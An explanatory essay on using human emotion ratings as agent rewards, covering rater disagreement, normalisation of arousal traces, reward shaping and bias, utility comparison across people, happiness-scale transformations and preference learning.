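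A somewhat larger comparison gives more modest support to the ordinal view. In *PAGAN*, Melhart, Liapis and Yannakakis (2019) had 36 people rate arousal in a shooting-game recording, a *Game of Thrones* trailer and a SEMAINE conversation. Each person used three tools, one with limits, one without, and one that recorded only "up" or "down". Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was highest for the up-or-down tool on the game, at 0.32. The same tool scored only 0.10 on the trailer, and it received the most votes for least intuitive. With the unlimited tool, raters agreed more on changes than on levels for both the game (0.20 to 0.15) and the trailer (0.18 to −0.02). With the limited tool, they agreed more on changes for the trailer but more on levels for the game. On the conversation, which most participants found the least interesting, agreement was close to zero with nearly every method.

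Comparing changes often helps, but even the best of these figures is low, so a few people's ratings of a video are an unreliable basis for a reward at any particular moment. Nobody can calculate this kind of agreement for the AGAIN recordings, because only the player rated each session. When two traces differ, the players may have played, felt or moved the cursor differently.

### A wheel without limits

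*RankTrace* (Lopes, Yannakakis and Liapis, 2017) introduced a rating tool that, like the cursor in AGAIN, has no upper or lower limit. People watch a recording and turn a wheel, much like a volume knob, to raise or lower their rating of one emotion as far as they like. They can see the whole trace they have drawn. Several participants who tried a pilot version with limits wanted to go beyond them.

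Lopes and colleagues tested the tool with fourteen people, who played a horror game while a wristband measured their skin conductance, then rated their tension from a recording. This produced 40 usable sessions, averaging about a minute and a half. The researchers cut each tension trace into windows around the moments when the player entered a new room. They calculated the trace's average level and average slope in each window, and compared how well each correlated with the strength of the skin responses. Correlations for the slope ranged from 0.05 to 0.19, depending on how they defined the windows and processed the data, and those for the level ranged from −0.07 to 0.06.

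The slope was the better predictor, but a weak one, since a correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation. The comparison also favoured the slope, because the researchers deliberately removed the slowly drifting level of skin conductance, leaving its quick responses to events. Those responses are themselves changes, so we would expect changes in the ratings to predict them better. The researchers did not test whether the level of the ratings is related to the slow part of the signal, or compare the unlimited wheel with a limited one.

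Yannakakis and colleagues describe another Malta experiment, by Elizabeth Camilleri and colleagues, that gives stronger support for slopes. Camilleri's team trained a model to predict arousal in some games, then tested it on a game it hadn't seen. The model beat the baseline when it learned from the slopes of the traces, but not when it learned from their levels.

### Predicting change and disagreement

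Most systems average several raters' traces and discard the differences between them. In *Emotions as Ambiguity-aware Ordinal Representations*, Wu, Barthet and colleagues (2025) also try to predict those differences. But the spread of ratings can be a misleading measure of disagreement. If one rater moves from 0.1 to 0.3 and another from 0.6 to 0.8, their ratings are far apart, but they agree completely about the change. Raters can also give similar values while disagreeing about the direction of change, as when one moves from 0.4 to 0.5 and another from 0.5 to 0.4.

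The team compared three targets for a neural network. The first, levels, is the raters' average and spread at each moment. The second, the group form, is how fast that average and spread are changing. The third is the average and spread of the raters' individual slopes. They tested all three on RECOLA, in which six people rated French conversations on a bounded scale, and on GameVibe, in which groups of five rated their engagement with clips of shooting games on an unbounded scale. The table compares levels with the group form for arousal in RECOLA and engagement in GameVibe. "Match" is the concordance correlation used in the rally experiments, and "direction" measures how well the prediction and the target move the same way.

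| | Average: match | Average: direction | Spread: match | Spread: direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECOLA, levels | 0.759 | 0.430 | 0.466 | 0.286 |
| RECOLA, changes | 0.726 | 0.506 | 0.354 | 0.286 |
| GameVibe, levels | 0.055 | 0.223 | 0.033 | 0.586 |
| GameVibe, changes | 0.250 | 0.297 | 0.173 | 0.112 |

With fixed limits, the network matched levels better than changes, for valence too, but changes gave better predictions of which way the average moved. Without limits, changes did better on everything except the direction of the spread, where levels did much better. Wu and colleagues attribute this to unlimited traces drifting apart as a clip goes on. The spread therefore nearly always grows, and a network that predicts growth will usually be right without having learned when people disagree.

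Each network predicts a different quantity, so the scores of 0.759 for levels and 0.726 for changes show only that levels were slightly easier to predict from speech, not that they describe emotion better. Wu's team acknowledges that the changes aren't strictly ordinal either. A slope of 0.2 is twice a slope of 0.1 only if the ratings measure amounts. The team also warns that changes alone may be the wrong choice for detecting moments of very high arousal, and suggests combining them with levels.

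### The case for amounts

Some psychologists think that emotions have measurable amounts but that people are bad at reporting them. In *Measuring the intensity of emotions*, Reisenzein and Junge (2024) describe methods in which people only rank feelings, or the differences between them. The researcher then assumes that a hidden quantity determines the answers and works out its values from them.

In a graded comparison, a participant might say which of two pictures is more disgusting and whether it is barely, a little or very much more disgusting. Software then assigns each picture a number so that the differences between the numbers fit the answers as closely as possible. Junge and Reisenzein (2013) found that scales built this way fitted theories of emotion better than ordinary ratings did, especially for individual participants. Yannakakis and colleagues report that these scales were also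 more reliable, with alphas of 0.94 to 0.98, compared with 0.82 to 0.87 for numerical ratings.

A scale can be reliable and still measure only order. *Metric scales for emotion measurement* (Junge and Reisenzein, 2016) therefore tested whether the rebuilt scales behave like amounts, which must obey rules that an order need not. One standard rule is that if the gap between A and B is larger than the gap between D and E, and the gap between B and C is larger than the gap between E and F, then the gap between A and C must be larger than the gap between D and F. If people's judgements often broke such rules, no set of amounts could explain them. The rebuilt scales seemed to pass the test.

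Yannakakis and colleagues acknowledge that this counts against the strongest form of the ordinal thesis. They write that the fault may lie in the reporting task rather than the underlying experience. If so, it is still good practice to ask people for comparisons, but as a way of recovering amounts. They add that the result may not hold for valence or arousal, because it concerns intensity, and their own figures show that raters agree unusually well about changes in intensity. Comparing two pictures is also easier than judging a game moment by moment. Each person's scale still has its own zero and unit, so the tests do not establish that a difference of 2 is as large for one person as for another.

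Treating ratings as amounts also often works in practice. The methodologist Geoff Norman compared an ordinary correlation, which assumes interval data, with one that uses only ranks, and found that the ordinary one still worked well. For clips that each showed one distinct and fairly steady emotion, agreement on the average FeelTrace rating was above 0.96 for both valence and arousal. Parthasarathy and colleagues trained software to rank emotional speech, and using only the comparisons that raters agreed on made it at most five percentage points more accurate than averaging the traces.

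Averaging the ratings is therefore a reasonable way to find out which of two very different clips is more arousing, but an agent that adds up a reward every second also needs ratings that measure how much more arousing it is.

### Why raters disagree

Raters can disagree for at least four reasons, which call for different responses. Suppose Ana rates three moments of a film at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and Ben rates them at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Ben may just be using a higher part of the scale, and if so a researcher can shift his ratings down. Carla rates the moments at 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and does so again a week later. She seems to feel differently about the film, and no adjustment that keeps her order will make her agree with Ana. Dan gives a different order each time. If his average rating for each moment stabilises over many ratings, the differences were noise. If the averages never stabilise, or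 depend on the wording of the question, he may have no settled reaction to report.

Ana's and Ben's ratings can't show whether Ben was really more excited than Ana. Yannakakis and colleagues suggest giving everyone the same reference point, such as a clip that all raters compare with the others. This makes the comparison explicit, but it puts Ana and Ben on one scale only if the reference clip affects them equally. Asking people to rate something twice is less informative for feelings than for opinions, because a scare may really be less frightening the second time.

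The possibility that people have no settled view has received the most attention in chatbot training. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some chatbot ratings reflect no preference at all. One annotator rated the same polite reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The team examined 44 cases in which one person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. By their own reading, the annotator had no real attitude in 25 of these and had made up a preference on the spot in 14. For example, one person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

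Wording also affected ratings. In PluriHarms, a dataset of people's ratings of how harmful requests to an AI are, annotators sometimes saw the same request in different words. About one in six of these pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rephrased version.

To see whether this affects the final labels, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated an inconsistency ratio for each annotator on each topic by dividing the variance of the annotator's ratings within the topic by the variance expected in a random selection of that annotator's ratings. They then repeatedly drew five annotators and labelled a request harmful if most of them rated it above 50. They report that removing the more inconsistent annotators flipped the majority label for 18.6% of requests.

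According to the appendix, 17 labels flipped when only the more consistent half of the annotators voted, and 11 flipped when only the less consistent half did, compared with using everyone. That totals 28 of the dataset's 150 requests, or 18.7%, so the headline figure appears to combine the two. If so, removing the less consistent half alone would have flipped about 11%. Some labels would also flip if the researchers removed half the annotators at random, but the paper doesn't report how many.

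The ratio may not isolate inconsistency either. Someone who rates every request about weapons at 80 gets a low ratio. Someone who gives 10 to a question about history, 50 to a borderline request and 90 to a request for instructions gets a higher one, although these ratings may be careful and stable. The half of raters counted as more consistent rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average, as one would expect if some of them condemned whole topics without distinguishing between requests. Filtering by this ratio could then remove a more lenient view along with the noise. The team leaves open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

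It is better established that the same people often rate the same thing very differently. Filtering raters by background would not have helped, because age, education, politics and similar traits explained almost none of the inconsistency. The raters were judging text, not reporting feelings, but quiet stretches of a game may raise the same difficulty as "Hello", because a player asked for a continuous rating has to leave the cursor somewhere, even with nothing in particular to report.

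### One target or many

The simplest way to handle the remaining differences between raters is to use a consensus target, such as the average trace in Go-Blend. If ratings contain independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 25 people's ratings has a standard error of 0.04. Averaging works less well when people really feel differently. If half the viewers of a scene report 0.2 and half report 0.8, the agent is trained to match an average of 0.5, which none of them reported. Keeping only the comparisons on which raters agree avoids this problem, but gives the agent no guidance on moments where they disagree.

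A separate model for each person would preserve Carla's unusual order and adjust for Ben's high ratings. But it would need much more data from each person, and in AGAIN each player supplied only two minutes per game. The brain-signal decoders that failed on new people had a similar problem because they needed fresh recordings from each new user. A personal model would also learn Dan's random answers as if they reflected his taste, which is why Ghafouri and colleagues want researchers to check that people answer consistently before personalising.

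As a compromise, the Malta group sorted rally players into four groups and used an average trace for each. Another compromise is a hierarchical model, which estimates a common pattern and each person's departure from it. Its estimates stay close to the common pattern for people who have supplied little data.

The remaining option is to predict a distribution, as Wu and colleagues do. For arousal and engagement, tracking how the group's average and spread changed worked better than modelling each rater's slope separately, probably because it smoothed out individual quirks. But an average and a spread can hide a divided audience. If half the viewers report 0.2 and half report 0.8, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.3, and a bell curve with those values peaks at 0.5, a rating nobody gave.

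A distribution of ratings also does not supply a reward by itself. Suppose everyone would rate one scene at 0.5, while half would rate another at 0.2 and half at 0.9. The second has the higher average, 0.55, but if the designer subtracts the spread of 0.35 as a penalty for disagreement, it scores only 0.2, below the first scene's 0.5. One of the rally agents had a milder penalty of this kind, which gave less credit for a match when the nearest players disagreed. Such a penalty is sensible if disagreement means that the ratings are unreliable. If it means that people want different things, the penalty steers the agent towards whatever divides them least, even if more ratings are collected.

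## What goes wrong when emotion ratings are normalised?

Before researchers can average several people's ratings, or subtract a penalty for disagreement, they must put them on a common scale. The raw traces in AGAIN don't have one, and Melhart and colleagues acknowledge that the unlimited cursor makes the data harder to use for tasks such as predicting a number. A player whose trace covers a wider range may have been more excited, or may just move the cursor further.

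Reward formulas often need a fixed range too. In raw cursor units, the rally agents' similarity score, (1 − |h − t|)², would be 4 for a gap of 3 between the borrowed arousal value and the target, but only 1 for a perfect match. Barthet and colleagues therefore assume values between 0 and 1, which they got by rescaling each session separately. This practice is still common. For example, Pinitas et al. shifted each trace back by a second, because players take time to react, and then rescaled each trace independently.

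### The formulas

In the formulas below, x is a raw rating. Each method makes a different assumption about people.

| Method | Formula | What it treats as equal |
|---|---|---|
| Per-session min-max | (x − session minimum) / (session maximum − session minimum) | Everyone's lowest moment, and everyone's highest |
| Per-session z-score | (x − session mean) / session standard deviation | Everyone's average moment, and everyone's typical variation |
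| Pooled min-max | (x − lowest rating by anyone) / (highest − lowest rating by anyone) | One unit of cursor movement, whoever makes it |

Z-scores, unlike min-max scores, have no fixed limits. A score of −1 means one standard deviation below that session's average. Pooled scaling preserves the differences between people in the raw data, so someone who moves the cursor across 400 units counts ten times as much as someone who uses 40.

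### Two raters, four moments

Raters A and B watch the same four moments of a game, P, Q, R and S. A rates their arousal at 0, 6, 10 and 5, and B rates it at 0, 6, 1 and 10. Both sets of ratings range from 0 to 10, so min-max scaling divides every rating by 10. The scaled ratings average 0.60 for Q and 0.55 for R, so an agent rewarded for high average arousal should prefer Q to R.

That preference is easily changed. The table shows what happens if the designer squares the scaled scores, or if B marks S at 40 instead of 10.

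| Treatment | Average for Q | Average for R | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 0.60 | 0.55 | Q |
| Min-max, then squared | 0.36 | 0.505 | R |
| Min-max, B marks S at 40 | 0.375 | 0.51 | R |
| Z-score | 0.32 | 0.26 | Q |
| Z-score, B marks S at 40 | −0.07 | 0.34 | R |
| Pooled, B marks S at 40 | 0.15 | 0.14 | Q |

Squaring the scores keeps each rater's order but shrinks middling scores more than high ones. It therefore lowers Q, which depends on two middling scores, more than R, which depends on one very high score. If the ratings carry only an order, the squared scores describe A and B as well as the original scores do, so the data give no reason to prefer Q to R.

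Marking S at 40 doesn't change B's opinion of Q and R, but it reduces B's scaled preference for Q over R from 0.5 to 0.125. A's preference for R over Q stays at 0.4, so A now decides the outcome. Z-scores have the same weakness. Pooled scaling avoids it here because it divides both raters' numbers by the same amount, but if B habitually moved the cursor ten times as far as A, B would decide almost everything.

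Barthet and colleagues applied such a curve when they squared the rally agents' similarity scores to penalise poor matches more harshly. Over a whole session, squaring can have the opposite effect. For example, one route might miss the target by 0.3 twice, while another matches it perfectly once and then misses by 0.7. Without squaring, their scores average 0.70 and 0.65, so the first route wins. With squaring, they average 0.49 and 0.545, so the agent should prefer the second route.

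### What a scaled trace leaves out

After normalisation, a bored player who moves the cursor between 0 and 3 and a terrified one who moves it between 0 and 300 both have traces that run from 0 to 1. This affects agents even when nobody averages the ratings, because an agent that uses players' arousal values may take one from the bored player and the next from the terrified one. The bored player's peak becomes 1 while the terrified player's second-worst scare may become 0.9, so an agent that maximised arousal would favour the bored player's peak.

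Per-session scaling also removes differences in intensity between one person's sessions. AGAIN's players rated nine games, including Pirates!, which Melhart and colleagues describe as having a relaxed pace, and Endless, one of the most frantic. After scaling, a player's most exciting moment in Pirates! has the same rating as their most exciting moment in Endless.

Scaling also magnifies trivial movements in a nearly flat trace, and the formula divides by zero on a completely flat one. Melhart's team removed the 28 sessions with the flattest traces, assuming that these players were not responding. This removes the worst cases, but it also excludes anyone who really did feel much the same throughout.

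A model trained on scaled traces can't recover the information that scaling removed. Pinitas et al. wanted a compact model that would be reliable for different players, so their method accounts for how much the model's prediction error varies between players. But they calculate those errors on traces that each run from 0 to 1, so a model could have small, equal errors for every player and still not show which player was more aroused.

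Min-max scaling also takes its minimum and maximum from only two moments, so a slip of the hand can set the scale for the whole session. The scaling even affects data that record only the direction of change. The AGAIN counts, for example, ignored changes smaller than a tenth of a player's range. Under that rule, if B had marked S at 100, B's earlier rise of 6 and fall of 5 would both have counted as no change.

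The scale is also unknown until the session ends. After P, Q and R, B's highest rating is 6, so a program that rescaled as it went along would give Q a value of 1. If B then marked S at 40, Q's value would drop to 0.15, but the agent would already have learned from the higher value. Researchers working with finished recordings know the extremes in advance, but the value they give an early moment still depends on what the player went through later, and the agent's description of its situation doesn't include that. A live system could take the limits from a person's previous sessions, but this assumes the person uses the cursor the same way every time.

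### When rescaling is harmless

If all the reward comes from one person, multiplying their ratings by 3 also triples the expected total reward of every policy, so the best policy remains the best. An exercise in Stanford's *CS234 ProblemSession2 Solutions* uses this to keep totals in a convenient range. If every reward is between 0 and R_max, no discounted total can exceed R_max / (1 − γ), so multiplying every reward by (1 − γ) / R_max puts all totals between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9 and a top reward of 10, the multiplier is 0.01. The size of the rewards may still affect how quickly an algorithm learns.

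In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified which changes to a reward function leave the best policy unchanged. Besides making the positive linear changes used in utility theory, a designer can add a reward for moving between states, provided it equals the difference between a number attached to the new state and one attached to the old. They proved that any other change may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the task.

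Min-max scaling of a single person's ratings can change which behaviour is optimal when episodes differ in length. The scaling subtracts one constant from every rating and divides by another. The division does not affect which behaviour is optimal. The subtraction is safe only if every episode lasts equally long, or if the task never ends, because then adding c to each reward adds c / (1 − γ) to the value of every state. Suppose a game has two routes, one that ends after two moments the player rated 4 and another that ends after six moments rated 1. Without discounting, the totals are 8 and 6. If the player's lowest rating in the whole game is −1 and the highest is 4, min-max scaling adds 1 to each rating and divides by 5. The short route now earns 2.0 and the long one 2.4, so the agent should choose the long route, even though the player rated its moments lower.

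The effect is well known in imitation learning, in which an agent learns to copy an expert. In one common method, a second network estimates the probability, D, that an action came from the expert, and the agent's reward rises with D. Some versions use −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and others use log D, which is never positive. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) explains the problem with each.

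When rewards are never negative, an agent can collect more reward by not finishing its task. Suppose that copying the expert earns R and anything else earns 0. An agent could follow the expert until the last step, then alternate forever between a wrong action and a right one. It would give up R now but receive R at every second step, starting with the next, for a discounted total of γR / (1 − γ²). This is more than R when the discount factor γ is above about 0.62. At γ = 0.9, stalling earns 4.7 times as much as finishing.

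With rewards that are never positive, the agent gains by ending the episode quickly, whether or not it has done the task. In one of the team's test environments, touching lava ended the episode just as reaching the goal did. This bias can also make a method look better than it is. In the simplest environments, agents completed the task even when D was fixed at 0.5 and so contained no information about the expert, because reaching the goal was the only way to stop the constant penalty.

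Jena and colleagues propose a reward that can be positive or negative, log D − log(1 − D), so that a stalling agent loses as much on each wrong action as it gains on each right one. Z-scores of emotion ratings can also be positive or negative, but zero is the person's average rating, so any moment below that average counts as a penalty. An agent would therefore have a reason to quit any stretch that was less exciting than usual, even if the player enjoyed it a lot.

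The data may not determine the constant. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers a function learned from people's preferences. Adding a constant to this function doesn't change how well it fits those preferences, but it can change whether ending the task is worthwhile. The paper's remedy is to add endless steps that earn 0 after each ending. For this to work with emotion ratings, a rating of 0 would have to mean that carrying on is no better than stopping, but a min-max score of 0 means only that the moment was the player's least intense.

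The Malta agents did not have the problem because their arousal rewards were averaged over the session rather than summed. Adding a constant to the reward at every moment would raise every route's average by the same amount.

### Why λ = 0.5 isn't an even split

Once a designer adds a game score to an emotional reward, multiplying the emotional reward by a constant is no longer harmless, because it changes the balance between the two. In Endless, Barthet and colleagues scaled both parts of the blended reward to run from 0 to 1 "to avoid uneven weighting". But the weighting may still be uneven, because a part that could take any value from 0 to 1 may hardly vary in practice.

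Across the five settings of λ, the trained agents' game score ranged from 0.25 to 0.79, while their arousal match ranged only from 0.72 to 0.79. With λ at 0.5, the blend halves both, so the gap between best and worst contributes 0.27 for score and 0.035 for arousal match. At these equal weights the agent will trade 0.01 of score for 0.01 of arousal match, but score has more influence because the agent can gain much more of it.

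The two ranges would count equally at a λ of about 0.89. The experiment tested no values between 0.75 and 1, which may explain why agents still played much like score-seekers at 0.75 but their performance collapsed at 1.

A designer could instead rescale each part so that its observed values run from 0 to 1, then weight the parts equally. Of the five sets of trained agents, those with λ at 0.75 would then come top with about 0.69, ahead of those with λ at 0.5, which would get 0.60. Agents trained on score alone or arousal alone would get 0.50. On the original scale with equal weights, the score-only agents come top, so two reasonable ways of weighting the parts equally favour different agents.

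The stretched version would turn a difference of 0.01 in arousal match, roughly the margin of error, into 0.14, and random play would earn 0.43 for arousal. The designer would also have to train agents first to find the ranges, and a longer search might find values outside them.

The result from Ng and colleagues suggests a way to use feelings without choosing a weight. The designer would give each state a number Φ for the arousal associated with it, and add γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state) to the game score at every step. With γ at 1, a route through arousal levels of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4, followed by an ending set to 0, adds 0.5, −0.3 and −0.4. The total is −0.2, and it would be the same for any other route from that start to an ending. The scale of the ratings therefore can't change which policy is best. But feelings can then only guide the agent while it learns, for instance towards exciting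 places worth exploring, and can never justify giving up any score. The method also requires arousal to depend only on the agent's present state, not on what the player has just been through.

### Comparing one person's feelings with another's

Economists faced the problem of adding up different people's feelings long before anyone trained an agent on them. They can describe a person's consistent choices with a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that differences between the numbers are meaningful for that person. The unit is arbitrary. The philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord point out in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that such functions alone can't tell us whether Alice's preference for coffee over tea is twice as strong as Bob's for beer over vodka. Alice's numbers would describe her choices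 just as well if they were all multiplied by 10, but adding them to Bob's would then give a different result.

Min-max scaling is known in this literature as the zero-one rule. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that it is the only way to compare the strength of different people's preferences, and that it is unfair. He took this as a reason not to equate well-being with getting what one prefers. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, disputes that it is the only way. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also reject that claim and offer alternatives.

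They prefer to give every function the same variance, which has the same effect as dividing by the standard deviation in a z-score. They focus on a person who is unsure which moral theory is right and has to weigh the theories against each other, but they expect the arguments to apply to comparisons between people as well. Their guiding idea is that theories the person finds equally likely should have equal influence.

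The zero-one rule fails this test when one function has only two levels and the other has rare extremes. In their example, Sophie gives a 1% chance to a theory that absolutely forbids lying, and 99% to a utilitarian theory whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. Under the zero-one rule, a lie is as bad on the first theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the second, so Sophie should not lie to a murderer at the door to save her family.

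Two players' ratings can span the same range but be distributed differently. For example, one player might rate half the moments 0 and half 1, while another rates nine moments at 0.45, nine at 0.55, one at 0 and one at 1. In a choice between a moment the second player rates 0.45 and one they rate 0.55, the first player's ratings can differ by 1, which gives the first player ten times the influence. Variance scaling, which divides ratings by each player's standard deviation, changes these differences to 2 and about 0.6. This makes the players more equal, but the first still has just over three times the influence in this choice.

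Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also try to derive the best method from formal versions of equal say. Variance scaling follows from reasonable assumptions under both of their approaches, but min-max scaling does under only one. They call their conclusion tentative.

Stuart Armstrong, who had worked with them on the problem, weighs the methods differently in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*. He finds that min-max scaling has the best formal properties, though he sees little sense in letting the worst possible outcome set the scale. One advantage is that duplicates don't affect it. Suppose rater A keeps playing and meets four more moments exactly like S, rating each one 5. A's minimum and maximum stay the same, so the min-max scores do too. But A's standard deviation falls from 3.6 to 2.5, which gives every difference A reports more weight under z-scoring. In the original example, the average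 z-score would rise to 0.56 for R but only to 0.39 for Q, so R would overtake Q even though everyone's ratings of both stayed the same. However, a reader of Armstrong's essay noted that variance is probably the easiest of these quantities to estimate from a sample, which matters when two minutes of play have to represent everything a person might feel.

Both methods give people a reason to misreport. If B knew that the agent would choose between Q and R, B could double their influence under min-max scaling by rating Q at 10 and R at 0. According to Armstrong, every method that scales each function separately can reward lying in some situation, although variance scaling resists lying in some cases where people don't know each other's values. Paid annotators of old recordings have little to gain from misreporting, unlike users who know that a system adapts to their ratings.

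### Scaling for each choice or across all of them

A designer also has to decide which moments to include when calculating a person's range or variance. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call a method narrow if it rescales for each decision and broad if it uses one scale for every decision the person might face. They prefer broad methods, partly because narrow ones can give circular advice.

A small example shows how. Three players rank three levels of a game:

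- Ana prefers the forest to the cave, and the cave to the castle.
- Ben prefers the cave to the castle, and the castle to the forest.
- Carla prefers the castle to the forest, and the forest to the cave.

If the designer compares two levels at a time and rescales the ratings for each pair, each player gives 1 to the level they prefer and 0 to the other. The forest beats the cave by two to one, the cave beats the castle, and the castle beats the forest, so no level is best, whatever the players' original ratings were.

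Narrow methods also hide how much is at stake in a decision, because they give every decision the same range for everyone. Per-session scaling, for example, gives each of the nine AGAIN games the same range. Using one scale for all nine of a player's sessions would be broader, and a calm game could then remain calmer than a frantic one. This would rely on the player moving the cursor by similar amounts for similar feelings over about 50 minutes, while starting a new trace for every game.

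Whether it is a mistake to treat the bored and the terrified player equally depends on what the scaling is for. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish between a claim about how strongly people feel, a decision to give people equal influence even though some feel more strongly, and a convention for cases where there is no fact about who feels more. Min-max scaling is a poor measurement of the two players' fear. It might still be a fair way for them to vote on the next level, since otherwise the player with the stronger reactions would get their way. The Malta agents are supposed to reproduce how players felt, so for them the scaling has to work as a measurement.

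### The dispute over happiness scales

Even if everybody used a scale in the same way, equal steps on it might not represent equal differences in feeling. Economists have argued about this since *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) questioned whether surveys can show which of two groups is happier on average. The paper showed that the standard statistical methods can't settle the ranking unless happiness varies by exactly the same amount in both groups. Otherwise, relabelling the scale can reverse the result. In the nine prominent areas of happiness research it examined, the data did not meet the conditions for ranking groups without such assumptions.

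The argument also applies to agents, because comparing two policies by their average reward is like comparing two groups by their average happiness. Suppose five players rate their excitement from 1 to 6. Under the first policy all five answer 5, and under the second they answer 3, 3, 4, 6 and 6. The first policy has the higher average, 5 to 4.4. But if the step from 5 to 6 is really much larger than the others, so that a 6 should count as 12, the second policy's average rises to 6.8 and it becomes the better policy, even though the order of the ratings hasn't changed.

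Some comparisons hold under any relabelling. *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research*, a reply by Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik, gives a simple test for when a reversal is possible. No relabelling can reverse the order of two groups if, at every point on the scale, one group has at least as large a share of answers above that point as the other. The order of the two policies can be reversed, because the first has more answers above 4 and the second has more above 5.

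*A Happy Probability* (2024) argues that researchers should ask how close feelings data come to measuring amounts, since a small departure may make no practical difference. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, provide the most direct evidence. They measure unevenness with a number, C, calculated from the gaps between neighbouring points on the scale:

C = √(variance of the gaps / largest possible variance of the gaps)

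C is 0 if all the gaps are equal, and 1 if one gap makes up the whole scale. Kaiser and Lepinteur estimated C in four ways in a sample of 1,268 people in the United Kingdom, using scales from 0 to 10.

| Method | Estimated C |
|---|---|
| Ask half the people to treat the scale as evenly spaced, and compare the answers | 0.105 |
| Compare ratings of one's own height with actual height | 0.111 |
| Compare ratings of one's own weight with actual weight | 0.151 |
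| Let people set the gaps themselves with sliders | 0.105 |

In the slider task, 42% said they had used evenly spaced steps. The four methods give different results for where the steps are wider, but all suggest that the unevenness is mild. Kaiser and Lepinteur consider values below 0.15 plausible and values above 0.30 unlikely.

They then recalculated results from published economics papers on well-being. About 60% of the estimated effects could change sign under some relabelling that kept the order, but only about 20% could under plausible relabellings. The relative sizes of the effects were much less robust. Even under plausible relabellings, the estimated effect of unemployment compared with that of income could vary by a factor of ten.

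This is only partly reassuring for reward design. The sign of an effect is enough for a researcher who wants to know whether unemployment makes people unhappy, but an agent that adds up rewards also needs the relative sizes of the effects.

In the two-rater example, the averages for Q and R are so close that a small amount of unevenness can reverse their order. Squaring has a C of about 0.19 on an 11-point scale, somewhat above the largest estimate, but a suitable distortion with a C of about 0.04 is enough. That is well below what Kaiser and Lepinteur found in any of their tests. No shared relabelling can put R above S, because R's scaled ratings are 0.1 and 1 and S's are 0.5 and 1, so S passes the test at every point.

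That guarantee disappears if A and B each have their own curve. Suppose A's 5 stands for almost nothing, while B's 1 is nearly as intense as B's 10. R would have two high ratings and S only one. Kaiser and Lepinteur measured how unevenly people use a scale, but not how far one person's scale stretches compared with another's, and they leave combining the two problems to future work. Their evidence therefore can't show whether the bored player's peak equals the terrified player's. It also comes mostly from life satisfaction questions answered on scales with fixed end points, whereas AGAIN's cursor has no ends.

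### What each remedy assumes

The easiest remedy is to tell people to use the scale evenly. Kaiser and Lepinteur told half their participants, for example, that the difference between 4 and 5 should be as large as that between 6 and 7. Researchers could likewise tell players who rate their arousal with a cursor to move it twice as far when the change in arousal is twice as large. This assumes that people can judge amounts of feeling and follow the instruction while watching their own game, and the same cursor movement could still mean different changes in arousal for different players.

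Another option is to compare medians instead of averages. In the two-policy example, the median answer is 5 under the first policy and 4 under the second, and relabelling 6 as 12 doesn't change that order. But medians work only if the relabelling is the same for everyone. They also ignore how strongly the people at either end feel, so a policy that terrified two players out of five could have the same median as one that terrified nobody.

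Response times may contain some of the missing information. Kaiser and Lepinteur describe a proposal by the economists Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer to use them, based on the finding that people answer faster when their feeling is further from the border between two answers. A quick "very tense" would then indicate more tension than a slow one. The method assumes that speed reflects the strength of the feeling and not, for instance, a person's reflexes. It suits separate questions better than a cursor that people move continuously.

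Researchers could also measure everyone's ratings in a common unit. One reader of Armstrong's essay suggested valuing a dollar equally on every scale, but warned of strange results for theories in which money has no value. Another problem is that a dollar usually matters less to a rich person. If a rich player and a poor one would each pay five dollars to avoid a scare, a dollar-based scale would treat the scare as equally bad for both, when it is probably worse for the poor player.

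If none of these assumptions seems safe, a designer can at least test how much the agent's behaviour depends on the scaling. Kaiser and Lepinteur search for the mildest unevenness that would overturn a result. Designers could do the same for an agent by retraining it with several plausible curves, with min-max and z-scores, and with some players' ratings stretched relative to others', then checking whether it behaves differently. If the agent was trained on A and B, its choice between Q and R would change repeatedly across these tests, and the designer would know to collect more ratings before relying on the agent.

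## Can a reward be built from the order of feelings alone?

One way to avoid choosing a scale is to base the reward only on the order of people's ratings. After their Endless experiment, Barthet and colleagues suggested designing a reward this way, because players had moved a cursor without limits and the researchers had turned its movements into amounts only afterwards. The usual method is preference learning, in which a program learns from pairs of moments, with each pair labelled to show which moment the person rated higher.

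### From a trace to a score

The program first cuts each trace into short windows and compares them. *PREFAB* (Moon, Melhart and colleagues, 2026) did this with the AGAIN recordings, labelling each three-second window by whether arousal was higher, lower or unchanged one second later. *LaScA* (2026) drops ambiguous cases by keeping a pair only if the change exceeds 10% or 20% of the earlier value. That rule still depends on where the scale has its zero. A rise from 0.10 to 0.13 counts because it is 30%, while a rise from 0.80 to 0.87 is more than twice as large but doesn't count because it is under 9%.

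The next step is to fit a function that gives every moment i a score, rᵢ. Most researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians first applied to ranking competitors in sport. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the probability that a judge prefers i to j as

P(i over j) = e^(rᵢ) / (e^(rᵢ) + e^(rⱼ)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(rᵢ − rⱼ)))

and the loss, which training tries to make small, as

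loss = −log P(higher-rated moment over lower-rated moment)

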